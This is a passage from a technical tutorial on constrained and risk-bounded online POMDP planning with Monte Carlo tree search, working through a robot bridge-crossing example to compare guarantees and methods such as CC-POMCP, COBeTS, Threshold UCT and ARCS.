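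Even inside the tree, a node's value is the average over every simulation that passed through it, including those that tried a bad action for the sake of exploration, so it can be far below the value of the best action there. Suppose that a fall carries a penalty of 1,000. Inspecting is then the best policy, with a value of 6.516, compared with 6 for taking the detour immediately. After a "cracked" report the robot should take the detour, since crossing is worth about −147. But if the search has visited this node 100 times and tried crossing in ten of them, the node's average is about −9.3. These exploratory crossings lower the estimate for inspecting to about 4.7, even if the rest of the tree is accurate, so the robot takes the detour without inspecting.

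The search can also overestimate an action's value. Suppose falls carry no penalty, but a separate rule forbids the robot from crossing after a "cracked" report. A search that doesn't apply the rule inside the tree can value inspecting at up to 8.8, because it counts crossings that the rule will block. With those crossings blocked, inspecting is worth only 8.516. The error from exploration shrinks as exploratory visits become a smaller share of the total, but the error from ignoring the rule remains until the planner prunes the forbidden actions from the tree.

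### No finished policy, and no check on the model

*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2008) explains that online planners plan only for the agent's current situation. There is therefore never a complete policy to verify. The agent's behaviour over 1,000 steps comes from 1,000 separate searches, each with its own random numbers, so the same history can lead to different actions in different runs. A verifier would have to cover every history the agent might encounter and every possible sampling outcome.

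The search tree contains a plan for later steps, but the agent searches again at each step and may depart from that plan. A proof about the plan in the current tree therefore does not necessarily cover what the agent does later. Even a small chance of a disastrous choice in each search adds up over a long run.

Every number in the search also comes from the simulator. The policy of inspecting first has a 0.002 probability of a fall because the simulated inspection catches nine cracks in ten. If a real inspection catches only half of them, the probability is 0.01, five times as high, but the search still produces the same figures. If the designer left cracked bridges out of the simulator, no simulation will include a fall, however many are run. This limitation applies to every theorem below and to the safety methods in later sections.

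### What a finite search can prove about return

Within the model, there are real theorems. Lim and colleagues compare a POMDP with a simplified problem in which the planner replaces each belief with $C$ weighted particles. Write $Q^*_{\mathbf P}(b,a)$ for the best expected return after taking action $a$ from belief $b$ in the original problem, and $Q^*_{\mathbf M}(\bar b,a)$ for the same quantity with the particle set $\bar b$ in the simplified one. For any accuracy $\varepsilon$ and any error probability $\delta$, there is a number of particles for which, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

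$$\left|Q^*_{\mathbf P}(b,a) - Q^*_{\mathbf M}(\bar b,a)\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every action } a$$

The theorem assumes a finite number of actions, bounded rewards, at most $D$ steps and an observation model that the planner can evaluate. It also limits how strongly observations can favor particular states. On the bridge, a "cracked" report is 7.8 times as likely from a cracked bridge as overall (0.9 versus 0.116), and this ratio must stay below a fixed bound for every possible sequence of observations. The error probability $\delta$ falls roughly as $C^D e^{-tC}$, where $t$ depends on the problem and the desired accuracy. The numbers of states and observations do not appear directly in this expression, which helps explain why particle methods work on very large problems.

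However, the theorem is impractical for choosing $C$. If the bridge problem has a discount factor of 0.95, the paper's formula gives about 200 billion particles for values within 1 point with 99% confidence. That many particles are sufficient but not necessary, and Lim and colleagues found that a modest number often works well in practice.

Another theorem in the same paper covers planners that search afresh at every step. If such a planner can solve the simplified problem to any desired accuracy, then with enough particles its expected return over the whole run is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. This solves the problem of the missing policy, at least for return. But the proof assumes that the planner updates its belief exactly, by Bayes' rule, between searches, so it doesn't apply to a robot whose particles have permanently lost the states that contain the crack.

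*Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Barenboim and Indelman, 2023) derives bounds that hold with certainty at any moment during the search. The bounds require a discrete problem and explicit probabilities for transitions, observations and the starting state. The planner counts each simulated trajectory once, multiplying the probabilities along it and adding the product to a running total.

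For a policy $\pi$, let $p_t$ be the total probability of the distinct trajectories that the planner has counted up to step $t$, and let $\bar V^\pi$ be the sum of their rewards, weighted by probability. Let $V_{\min,t}$ be the lowest return possible from step $t$ onwards. For a run that ends at step $T$,

$$V^\pi(b_0) \;\ge\; \bar V^\pi + V_{\min,0}\,(1-p_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} V_{\min,t+1}\,(p_t - p_{t+1})$$

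Replacing each $V_{\min,t}$ with the highest possible return $V_{\max,t}$ gives an upper bound. Both bounds include the exact contribution of the counted trajectories and use the lowest or highest possible return for the rest.

In the bridge example, suppose the search has simulated only crossings of a sound bridge. Averaging the returns would give a value of 10. The bounds are 9.8 and 10, because the outcomes not yet simulated have a total probability of 0.02 and could return anything from 0 to 10. After one simulation of a cracked bridge, both bounds are exactly 9.8.

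The bounds also let a planner discard an action with certainty once that action's upper bound falls below another action's lower bound. If only one action is left, it is optimal and the search can stop. A 2025 extended version of the paper proved that a search guided by the bounds reaches the optimal value after a finite number of iterations, even when it samples both states and observations.

In that version's experiments, using the bounds to guide the planner had mixed effects on performance. On Tiger, in which an agent listens at two doors to work out which one hides a tiger, the guided planner averaged 1.53 over 15 steps, compared with −5.59 for POMCP. On a navigation task it did worse, scoring 61.2 to POMCP's 68.5. Barenboim and Indelman also combined the bounds with POMCP's usual exploration bonus and measured how long the planner took to prove an action optimal. The bonus faded too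 quickly for the planner to reach a proof, even at settings well above typical ones.

These bounds don't extend to continuous observations. Kong and Indelman handle those by grouping similar observations into cells. Their error bound has one term for the search and another for the grouping, and it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a three-step task, after 5,000 simulations, the bound was 2.02 at 90% confidence. Rewards in the task lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, so no return can exceed 2.85, and the bound is about 70% of the possible range. Nearly all of the bound comes from the grouping. With the paper's settings, the search term is about 0.13, but it grows quickly as the required confidence rises. At an error probability of one in 10,000, it would be 4.0, which is more than the whole range.

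### From return to the probability of failure

A tight bound on a planner's expected return can imply that the planner does not always follow the safer policy. On the bridge, the optimal expected return is 9.8, while the safer policy of inspecting first returns 8.516. If a planner were proven to come within 1 point of the optimum, its expected return would be at least 8.8, so the robot could not always inspect first.

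A planner can also estimate a value accurately and still miss a hazard. If none of its particles include the crack, it values crossing at 10 instead of 9.8. The error of 0.2 is well within a tolerance of 1, but the planner assigns zero probability to a fall. In general, a hazard with probability $p$ and loss $\ell$ changes the expected return by $p\ell$, so a guarantee with tolerance $\varepsilon$ can hold even when the planner misses a hazard for which $p\ell$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$.

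A penalty $M$ connects the two quantities if the designer knows a completely safe policy. The earlier bound for an exact optimum then extends to a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, whose risk is at most

$$\frac{V_{\max} - V_{\text{safe}} + \varepsilon}{M}$$

For the bridge with $M = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, this is 0.0058. But the penalty also raises the largest reward or loss from 10 to about 1,000. The number of particles in Lim and colleagues' formula grows with the square of that maximum, so keeping the same $\varepsilon$ takes at least 10,000 times as many particles.

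The planner can also replace the average with a quantity that gives more weight to bad outcomes. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* analyses a search that does this with the entropic risk measure, $-\frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{-\theta R}]$, where $R$ is the return and a larger $\theta$ means more aversion to risk. With $\theta = 1$, crossing the bridge at once scores 3.9 and the detour scores 6, so the robot takes the detour. If the measure has the value $v$, the probability of a return of $r$ or less is at most $e^{\theta(r - v)}$. A robot that crosses at once gets a return of 0 only if it falls, and the bound on the probability of that return is 0.02004, almost exactly the true probability. But the planner still has to estimate $v$, which on the bridge depends almost entirely on the rare simulations in which the robot falls.

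The most direct approach is to use Barenboim and Indelman's theorem to bound the probability of failure itself. If the reward is −1 when a run first enters $U$ and 0 otherwise, the expected return is minus the probability of failure. The theorem then gives a lower bound on that probability, which is the total probability of the counted trajectories that fail, and an upper bound, which is that total plus all the probability not yet counted.

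One policy is to inspect the bridge and cross only if the report is "sound". Under this policy, the probability of a fall lies between 0 and 0.02 once the search has counted both possible reports from a sound bridge. The upper limit drops to 0.002 once the search has also counted a "cracked" report from a cracked bridge. This proves that the risk is below 0.01, even though the search has not simulated a fall.

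This works only for a fixed policy. If the planner chooses actions to minimise failure while it computes the bounds, they apply to the lowest risk that any policy can achieve. In the bridge example that risk is zero, because the robot can take the detour, but this does not bound the risk for a robot that crosses. The planner must therefore first choose a policy based on return, then bound that policy's risk separately, and then follow that policy rather than search again without repeating the check.

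Long runs are a bigger obstacle, because the total probability of the trajectories not yet simulated shrinks very slowly. If each of 15 steps has ten equally likely outcomes, there are $10^{15}$ trajectories, and a million simulations cover at most a billionth of the total probability. Even if none of them fails, the proven upper limit on the probability of failure is no lower than 0.999999999.

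## Putting a price on violations

A planner can also build the safety requirement into the search instead of checking a policy afterwards. One way is to put a price on each unit of expected cost and adjust that price until the best policy fits the budget. This works like the fixed penalty described earlier, except that the designer sets the budget and the algorithm searches for the price, so the designer doesn't have to guess it.

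### From a budget to a price

Let $V_R^\pi$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ from the starting belief, $V_C^\pi$ its expected cost, and $\hat c$ the budget. The problem under an expected-cost constraint is equivalent to

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \Big[ V_R^\pi - \lambda\,\big(V_C^\pi - \hat c\big) \Big]$$

The number $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, the amount of return subtracted for each unit of expected cost above the budget. If a policy exceeds the budget, $V_C^\pi - \hat c$ is positive, so increasing $\lambda$ lowers the expression without limit. If the policy is within the budget, the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$, where only the return is left. The maximum over policies is therefore the highest return among policies that stay within the budget.

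Swapping the order gives a problem that suits a planner better:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big[ \max_\pi \big( V_R^\pi - \lambda V_C^\pi \big) + \lambda \hat c \Big]$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, the inner problem is an ordinary POMDP with reward $R - \lambda C$. Swapping a maximum and a minimum can change the answer in general, but here it doesn't, provided that policies may randomise. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, also proved that the expression in brackets is a convex, piecewise linear function of $\lambda$, so it has no false minima. An algorithm can find the best price by repeatedly solving the inner problem and then setting

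$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(V_C^\pi - \hat c)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The price rises when the current best policy overspends and falls when it underspends. This procedure is called dual ascent.

### The bridge at a price of 71.3

Let a fall cost 1 and let the budget be 0.01. At price $\lambda$, the expression in brackets is the largest of these:

- $9.8 - 0.01\lambda$ for crossing at once;
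- $8.516 + 0.008\lambda$ for inspecting first and crossing only on a "sound" report;
- $6 + 0.01\lambda$ for the detour.

The maximum starts at 9.8, falls until the first two lines meet at a price of about 71.3, and then rises. That price is the same as the threshold for a fixed penalty. The lowest value of the maximum, 9.087, is the best return available within the budget. The price also shows how much the budget matters, since raising the budget from 0.010 to 0.011 would add about 0.071 to the return.

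Suppose the algorithm starts at a price of zero with $\alpha = 1{,}000$. Crossing at once is best and costs 0.01 more than the budget, so the price rises by 10 each round until it reaches 80, where inspecting first is best. That policy costs 0.008 less than the budget, so the price drops by 8 each round, to 72 and then to 64, where crossing at once is best again. From there the price repeats a nine-round cycle, in which crossing at once is best in four rounds and inspecting first is best in five.

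So the price circles 71.3 without settling, and neither policy is the answer. Below 71.3, the robot crosses at once with a risk of 0.02, twice the limit. Above it, the robot inspects first and uses only a fifth of its budget. At exactly 71.3 the two policies tie, and so does every random mixture of them. If the robot crosses at once with probability $p$, the mixture uses the whole budget when

$$0.02\,p + 0.002\,(1-p) = 0.01$$

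This gives $p = 4/9$ (0.444), the same share as in the cycle, and a return of 9.087, as found above. No fixed penalty would produce this policy by itself, because a penalty of 71.3 only makes the planner indifferent between the two options.

Out of 900 robots that follow the mixture, about 400 cross without inspecting the bridge, and the other 500 inspect first. On average, eight of the first group and one of the second fall, which gives a failure rate of 0.01, exactly the limit. But once the random draw has sent a robot across without inspecting, its risk is 0.02, and anyone who saw the draw would know that. The mixture is easier to defend for a large fleet of cheap robots than for a single vehicle with a passenger. A designer who can't accept the random draw has to make every robot inspect first, which lowers the expected return by 0.571.

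### CC-POMCP

Solving a whole POMDP at every price would take far too long online. Lee and colleagues' planner, Cost-Constrained POMCP or CC-POMCP, adjusts the price during a single search:

1. Each node stores two averages for each action, the return $Q_R(h,a)$ and the cost $Q_C(h,a)$. A simulation descends the tree as in POMCP, but it takes the action with the highest
$$Q_R(h,a) - \lambda\, Q_C(h,a) + \kappa \sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}}$$
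where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the exploration bonus.
2. The simulation passes its return and its cost back up the path separately.
3. The planner finds the root action $a$ that is best at the current price and adds $\alpha_n\,(Q_C(h_0,a) - \hat c)$ to $\lambda$, where $h_0$ is the history at the root. It keeps $\lambda$ between zero and a ceiling.
4. When time runs out, the planner collects the root actions whose values at the final price are nearly tied. A small linear program chooses their probabilities so that the expected cost comes as close as possible to $\hat c$.
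5. The agent draws an action from these probabilities, and the planner works out a budget for the remaining steps.

Because the planner keeps the averages separate, it can immediately apply a new price $\lambda$ to all the simulations so far. If it stored only the combined score, every change in $\lambda$ would make the old averages useless.

The ceiling in step 3 is $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})/(\tau(1-\gamma))$, where $\tau$ is the amount by which some policy stays under the budget. The numerator divided by $1-\gamma$ is the largest possible difference between two returns. In the bridge example, returns range from −1 to 10 and the detour uses none of the 0.01 budget, so the ceiling is $11/0.01 = 1{,}100$. If no policy stays under the budget, there is no finite ceiling.

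Lee and colleagues tested CC-POMCP on versions of RockSample that assigned a cost of 1 to each use of the sensor and each action with a negative reward, with a cost limit of 1. On a map with 3,201 states, CC-POMCP averaged a return of 11.36 at a cost of 0.79, while an offline solver returned 12.77. On a map with 12,544 states, the offline solver's policy still exceeded the cost limit after ten minutes of computation, while CC-POMCP returned 9.36 at a cost of 0.56. CC-POMCP also stayed within the limit on a map with over 7 million states.

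A simpler planner in the same tests put no price on violations and instead blocked every action whose estimated cost was above the limit. Early simulations are mostly random and therefore have high costs, so the planner blocked nearly every action, fell back on random ones and incurred a cost of 12.74 on the smallest map.

The planner did not always stay within the cost limit. In a test on the video game Pong, with the full state visible, it incurred a cost for moving its paddle away from the centre. With a limit of 50, its total cost was 49.95 and it won by about 21 points to 3. With a limit of 20, its total cost was 25.36, more than a quarter over the limit, and it lost by about 20 points to 2.

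### The budget for the next step

Once the agent has acted, some of the expected cost lies behind it and some belonged to actions that it did not draw. Lee and colleagues give two rules for the new budget. In the text, it is the expected cost of the planned policy from the belief that the agent has reached. The pseudocode instead computes

$$\hat c' = \frac{\hat c - \pi(a)\,\bar c(a) - \sum_{a' \ne a} \pi(a')\, Q_C(a')}{\gamma\, \pi(a)}$$

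where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of the action drawn and $\bar c(a)$ is its average immediate cost.

If the draw tells the robot to inspect the bridge, the second rule gives $(0.01 - \tfrac49 \times 0.02)/\tfrac59 = 0.002$, which is the correct expected cost of the remaining plan before the report arrives. But the formula doesn't depend on the observation, so the budget is 0.002 after either report. After a "sound" report, crossing has an expected cost of 0.00226, slightly over the budget, so the robot has to take the detour 11.6% of the time. After a "cracked" report, the same budget lets it cross 1.3% of the time. The overall risk is still 0.002, but the return from inspecting first drops from 8.516 to 8.112. The first rule avoids this because it sets the budget to 0.00226 after "sound" and to zero after "cracked".

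On other problems, the second rule can break the limit. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a budget of 0.5 in which an action leads to one of two states, each with probability 1/2. In the first state, a cost of 1 is unavoidable, which already accounts for the whole budget. In the second, the agent can incur cost to gain reward, but it should incur none. CC-POMCP keeps a budget of 0.5 in both states and uses it in the second, so the expected cost is $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. More search does not fix this, because the error is in how CC-POMCP updates the budget.

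### What happens when the search stops early

Dual ascent with exact solutions converges if the step sizes $\alpha_n$ add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. For CC-POMCP, Lee and colleagues prove the weaker result that, as the number of simulations goes to infinity, either the price on violations moves in the right direction or the policy's cost is already close to the budget. The theorem assumes that the planner resets its tree after each price update, but the pseudocode doesn't do this. It also assumes the UCT convergence rate whose original proof Shah, Xie and Xu called incomplete. The result holds only in the limit, so it doesn't cover the policy the planner has when its time runs out.

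The choice of step sizes can greatly affect how quickly the price converges. If the bridge search starts at a price of zero and all its cost estimates are exact, the price reaches 71.3 after about 700 updates with step sizes of $1{,}000/n$, but takes more than $10^{30}$ updates with $100/n$. Both choices satisfy the conditions of the convergence theorem. Until the price gets close to 71.3, the planner returns the policy of crossing at once, which has twice the permitted risk.

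The cost estimates are also inexact. Estimating the risk of crossing to within a standard error of 0.002 takes about 4,900 simulated crossings. If none of the particles contains a cracked bridge, every action has an estimated cost of zero. The price then falls to zero, and the robot crosses while appearing to stay within its budget.

Exploration has the opposite effect. If the search tries crossing after one "cracked" report in ten, the estimated cost of inspecting first rises from 0.002 to 0.0038. The planner then chooses to cross uninspected less often than the budget allows. Zhitnikov and Indelman identify this averaging of unsafe actions into cost estimates as a general problem with price-based search and avoid it by pruning. A large multiplier also slows convergence, as a large penalty does. Tight budgets on rare accidents tend to produce large multipliers, so the method tends to be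 slowest when safety requirements are strictest.

A reviewer whose comments NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper objected that pricing violations is equivalent to constraining them only when the policy is optimal, and a search with limited time finds only an approximately optimal one. The reviewer concluded that the method is of no use where the constraint must hold. That conclusion is fair for a hard limit on a single robot, but too harsh where exceeding the limit by a few percent would do no harm.

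### Continuous spaces and ready-made controllers

In 2022, the planners CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW extended the method to continuous actions and observations by adding separate cost averages and a price on violations to POMCPOW and PFT-DPW. As with CC-POMCP, a short search may return a policy that breaks the limit.

Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning*, remove it for some problems by searching over whole manoeuvres. Each manoeuvre, or option, is a controller that the designer writes beforehand, along with the beliefs in which it may start and a rule for when it ends. "Drive towards the light until the position is certain enough" is one example. The planner, COBeTS, still uses a price to guide its search, but it hands each option the remaining budget:

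$$\hat c_e = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\hat c - C_{e-1}}{\gamma^{t_e}}\right)$$

Here $C_{e-1}$ is the discounted expected cost of the steps already taken and $t_e$ is the time at which the option starts. An option is locally feasible if its expected cost is at most $\hat c_e$. Jamgochian and colleagues prove that if every option is locally feasible, the whole run stays within the original budget, no matter how few simulations the planner completes. The search then affects only the return. For the bridge, the designer could supply one option that takes the detour and another that inspects the bridge and crosses only if the report is "sound". A search that stopped after one simulation might choose the worse option, but it could not send the robot across the bridge without inspecting it first.

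The formal definition of local feasibility counts all costs until the end of the run, including those of later options, so it's not enough for each option to keep its own average cost within the remaining budget. Suppose a robot faces two bridges with a budget of 0.002. At the first, inspecting and then crossing only on a "sound" report has an average cost of exactly 0.002. After a "sound" report, the robot is slightly over budget, and the formula resets its budget to zero. After a "cracked" report, which has probability 0.116, it has incurred no cost and may use another 0.002 on the second bridge. The total average cost is $0.002 + 0.116 \times 0.002$, about 12% over the limit. A designer can avoid this by keeping each option within its budget after every possible sequence of observations.

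Options also make the search much smaller. With ten combinations of action and observation at each step, a full tree 12 steps deep has about $10^{12}$ branches. If each option lasts four steps and the branching stays the same, the tree has about 1,000.

The 2023 experiments included LightDark, a version of the earlier light task with a forbidden zone just beyond the light. Each step in the zone adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is 0.1. Jumping straight to the light would put the robot in the zone about half the time. Over 100 runs, COBeTS averaged a return of 68.6 at a cost of 0.027. CPFT-DPW averaged 5.9 and CPOMCPOW −9.2, both within the limit. CPFT-DPW had scored 51.9 on the task in its original 2022 tests, so COBeTS's lead probably depends a good deal on settings. When given only feasible options, COBeTS met the limit even with very few simulations, whereas CPFT-DPW needed more.

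In a simulation of underground carbon storage with a leakage limit of one millionth, CPOMCPOW's average leakage was ten times the limit, though this came from only ten runs. COBeTS had no leakage and more than twice the return. Its success depends partly on the designer's knowledge of the task. If nobody can write a feasible controller, the planner again satisfies the limit only as the search converges.

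### Learning the costs before deployment

A planner could also do the slow part of the work in advance. Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023), in *C-MCTS*, tune the price offline in a detailed simulator, and use the runs at different prices to train a group of neural networks that predict future cost. During deployment there is no price. When the search considers action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, it prunes that branch if

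$$\sum_{k<t} \gamma^k c(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^t\, \hat Q(s_t,a_t) > \hat c$$

where $\hat Q$ is the networks' average prediction, which C-MCTS uses as a "safety critic". With a perfect critic, the robot at the bridge would never cross uninspected, because 0.02 exceeds 0.01. It would inspect first and then cross only on a "sound" report, without any randomisation.

C-MCTS is designed for fully observed problems. The version of RockSample used to test it gives the agent its updated probabilities for each rock, so the belief is in effect part of a visible state. On three maps, C-MCTS with about 1,000 simulations per decision matched or beat the return of CC-POMCP's fully observed version with about a million. The comparison excludes training time. In a windy grid world, C-MCTS had no violations even though its planning simulator ignored the wind, because its critic had been trained in a simulator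 that included it.

The treatment of uncertain predictions is less reassuring, because the search ignores a prediction and leaves the action in the tree if the networks disagree by more than a threshold. A dangerous action can therefore be more likely to survive pruning in a state unlike anything in the training data. When Parthasarathy and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, the search ignored most of the predictions, and the average cost rose above the limit. Blocking an action when the networks disagree would make more sense for safety, though it would reduce the return somewhat.

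### Keeping every price at once

A single multiplier describes one trade-off between cost and return at a time, and Kurečka and colleagues argue that this is why CC-POMCP converges slowly. Until the multiplier is right, the search gathers data from policies that are too cautious or too risky. Their planner, Threshold UCT, stores a Pareto curve at each node, which contains the combinations of cost and return that no other policy or mixture of policies can improve on in both respects.

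For the bridge, the corners of the curve are $(0, 6)$, $(0.002, 8.516)$ and $(0.02, 9.8)$. The slope is 1,258 between the first two and 71.3 between the last two, which is the same price as before. The curve contains the answer for every price and every budget. At each step, Threshold UCT finds the corners on either side of its budget and mixes the matching actions to use exactly that budget. With a budget of 0.01, this again gives probabilities of 4/9 and 5/9.

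The curves also give a valid way to pass on the budget. After the planner has drawn an action, it divides the expected cost among the possible outcomes according to the plan behind the chosen point on the curve. For an inspection, it assigns 0.00226 to a "sound" report and zero to a "cracked" one, for an expected cost of 0.002. The guarantee is still only asymptotic. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, some number of simulations per step keeps the expected cost below $\hat c + \varepsilon$, but the theorem does not give that number.

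Kurečka and colleagues built Threshold UCT for fully observed problems and compared it with other planners in about 4,000 configurations, running each 300 times. On small maps with traps that could destroy the robot, Threshold UCT kept its average cost within the limit in 78% of configurations, compared with 59% for CC-POMCP. In a simulation of maintenance trips around Manhattan, Threshold UCT met the limit in 75% of configurations and CC-POMCP in 94%. But CC-POMCP turned down nearly every job, and its return was up to ten times lower. RAMCP, which ignores cost during the search and applies the constraint only afterwards, met the limit in 25% of the Manhattan configurations.

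These percentages understate how well Threshold UCT works, because it aims for an expected cost right at the limit. Even a flawless planner of this kind would have a measured average slightly above the limit about half the time. On a looser test that allowed an expected cost up to 0.05 above the limit, Threshold UCT passed in every Manhattan configuration. That margin may be acceptable for late deliveries, but it is five times the limit for the bridge.

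### Work in 2025 and 2026

More recent papers penalize different quantities. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) applies the penalty to the conditional value at risk, the average cost in the worst few percent of runs. Each node has its own multiplier and its own remaining budget. The planner, CVaR-MCTS, also assumes a visible state. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, it has a bound on regret, the return lost through imperfect choices. Conditional value at risk would add little in the bridge example, where a fall has a cost of 1 and anything else has a cost of 0. The average over the worst 5% of runs is then 20 times the probability of a fall, or 0.4 for crossing at once and 0.04 for inspecting first. The measure is more useful when accidents differ in severity.

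Other constraints do not fit the method. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers limits on the highest cost during a run instead of the total. In its example, an agent can take 4 points and stop, or take 8 points at a cost of 0.5 and continue, with a discount factor of 0.9. It must use the same probabilities at every step, and the limit requires it to stop with probability at least 0.2. The best permitted return is then 25.7. The best price, 152, gives a value of 64.8, which no permitted policy can reach. That value is an average of the returns from always continuing (80) and always stopping (4), with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. An agent that chooses at random again at every step can't achieve this average, because it soon stops.

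*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, October 2026) gives a guarantee for a finite amount of computation, though for learning rather than tree search. The method replaces the full history with the last $l$ actions and the last $l+1$ observations, and adjusts the policy and the price together. The theorem bounds both the lost return and the excess cost, averaged over a finite number of rounds. Individual policies can still exceed the budget even when the average excess is small, as in the nine-round cycle on the bridge.

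Forgetting old observations changes a policy's expected cost by at most

$$\delta(l) = \frac{2\,(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

so the designer can restore a safe margin by lowering the budget by $\delta(l)$. Here $\kappa$ measures how quickly new observations make old ones irrelevant. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, a margin of 0.01 requires $l = 17$. Even with two actions and two observations, there are then about 34 billion possible windows. The bound also requires any two beliefs to move closer together after every action and observation. The bridge fails this condition, because its state never changes and an uninformative action leaves the robot's belief as it was.

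## Keeping a risk budget across replanning

A limit on the risk of a whole run leaves open how much risk the robot may take after each observation. Suppose the operator makes the bridge inspection compulsory and limits the risk of a fall to 0.01. Crossing after every "sound" report adds 0.002 to the risk of the run. If the robot also crosses after a "cracked" report with probability $q$, it adds $0.116 \times 0.155 \times q$, or $0.018q$. The limit requires

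$$0.002 + 0.018\,q \le 0.01$$

so $q$ can be as high as 4/9. Even after a "cracked" report, crossing pays more on average than the detour, so the best policy within the limit uses the whole allowance. The robot learns that the probability of a crack has risen from 2% to 15.5%, and in 44% of such cases it crosses anyway. It stays within the limit only because it gets this report in just 11.6% of runs. Its expected return is 8.642, compared with 8.516 if it always heeds the warning.

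A planner that searches again at every step may not carry out such a plan. If it applies the limit of 0.01 again after the "cracked" report, it can cross at most 6.4% of the time, because $0.01/0.155 = 0.064$. That is safer, but the first search chose its actions assuming the robot would take more risk later. Ho and colleagues measured the effect in a simplified version of their cave problem. The best policy under a limit applied at the start averaged a return of 12.00. When the solver replanned at every step with its remaining budget, the average fell to 6.12. A policy that began with a different action averaged 10.00 and stayed within the limit throughout.

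### A limit after every history

Ho and colleagues' remedy is the recursively constrained POMDP, which applies the cost limit after every history that the policy can produce. Let $C(b,a)$ be the expected cost of action $a$ under belief $b$. The remaining budget $d$ starts at $\hat c$ and changes with each action:

$$d(h_0) = \hat c, \qquad d(h_{t+1}) = \frac{d(h_t) - C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma}$$

After every history $h_t$, the expected cost of the rest of the policy must be at most $d(h_t)$.

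In the bridge example, inspecting adds no risk of a fall, so the budget is still 0.01 after either report. Crossing after a "sound" report has an expected cost of 0.00226, which is within the budget, but crossing after a "cracked" report has an expected cost of 0.155, which exceeds it. Choosing at random can't get around the limit, because the action drawn becomes part of the history. Once the robot has started across after a "cracked" report, its remaining budget is −0.145, however unlikely it was to draw that action.

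The observation does not appear in the formula for $d$, so each branch receives the full remaining budget rather than a share of it. If every branch stays within its budget, the step before them does too. A planner can therefore solve the branches separately and work backwards. Ho and colleagues proved that some deterministic policy is optimal if at least one policy meets the limits, and that replanning with the remaining budget doesn't change the optimal return.

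The stricter limit can leave some of the risk budget unused. On the earlier route with 100 bridges, a robot with a chance constraint of 0.01 could apply the inspection rule at five bridges and would cross 4.4 of them on average. With a recursive limit, it can cross after each of the first four "sound" reports, but a fifth crossing would raise the accumulated cost to 0.0113.

Discounting also loosens the limit over time, because dividing by $\gamma$ at each step enlarges any unspent budget. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an unspent 0.01 grows past 0.155 after 54 steps, so a robot that waited that long after a "cracked" report could cross. A designer who wants to limit accidents should leave costs undiscounted and give the run a fixed end.

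Ho and colleagues' algorithm, ARCS, works offline. It first computes a policy that keeps expected cost as low as possible, ignoring reward. It then grows a tree in which each node combines a belief with a remaining budget, and stores upper and lower bounds on the return and cost from there. If the lower bound on cost exceeds the budget, ARCS prunes the node. Where the tree ends, the low-cost policy takes over. If that policy costs at most $C_{\max}$ per step, a budget of $d$ lasts for at least

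$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{\log\big(1 - (1-\gamma)\,d/C_{\max}\big)}{\log \gamma} \right\rfloor$$

steps. For example, a budget of 1 lasts at least 13 steps if each step costs up to 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.95$. If each step costs 0.05 or less, the budget never runs out. ARCS stops when it has shown that no branch will ever exceed its budget and that the return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Any policy it returns is therefore sound, but on some problems it may never stop.

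In tests on six problems, with up to 300 seconds of computation, ARCS never exceeded its remaining budget. CGCP, an offline solver that applies a limit only at the start, exceeded its remaining budget in 36% to 75% of runs. It wasn't designed to prevent this, so the figures mainly show how common such overruns are among good policies for the ordinary problem, where only the initial limit applies. Replanning at every step lowered the rate on most of the problems, but the rate was still between 14% and 78% on five of the six.

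ARCS averaged slightly less return than CGCP on the RockSample map with 3,201 states (11.77 versus 11.98) and much less on the map with 12,544 states (6.61 versus 10.78). Slow search may explain part of the larger gap. When Ho and colleagues raised the cost limit so high that it no longer mattered, ARCS reached only 15.3 on the smaller map after 1,000 seconds, compared with 24.0 for an ordinary solver.

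### A separate price for each history

An online planner can use the same budget recursion to set the Lagrange multipliers that penalize risk. CC-POMCP, described above, applies one multiplier throughout its search tree. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this steers the search badly. The desired plan takes a first step that can lead to safe or unsafe continuations, then acts cautiously. A high multiplier keeps the search away from the first step, while a low one leads it on to the unsafe continuation.

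Their method, recursive dual ascent, stores a separate multiplier $\lambda(h)$ at each history. A new node copies its parent's multiplier. After each simulation that passes through the node, the planner adjusts the multiplier by dual ascent as before, but compares the estimated cost with the budget remaining at that node instead of the original limit. It computes the remaining budget with Ho and colleagues' recursion, using estimated costs. After a "sound" report on the bridge, the multiplier falls to zero and the robot crosses. After a "cracked" report, the multiplier settles near 15.8, where crossing and the detour tie. The planner may still choose at random between them, so the robot can cross up to 6.4% of the time, which Ho and colleagues' rule forbids.

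The plan that Stocco and colleagues call optimal, and that a single penalty weight misses, is optimal only if the agent is not allowed to randomise. If an action sequence isn't best under any penalty weight, some random mixture of other policies has the same expected cost and a higher return. The case for local penalty weights is therefore strongest when the designer objects to such mixtures or cares about the budget later in the run.

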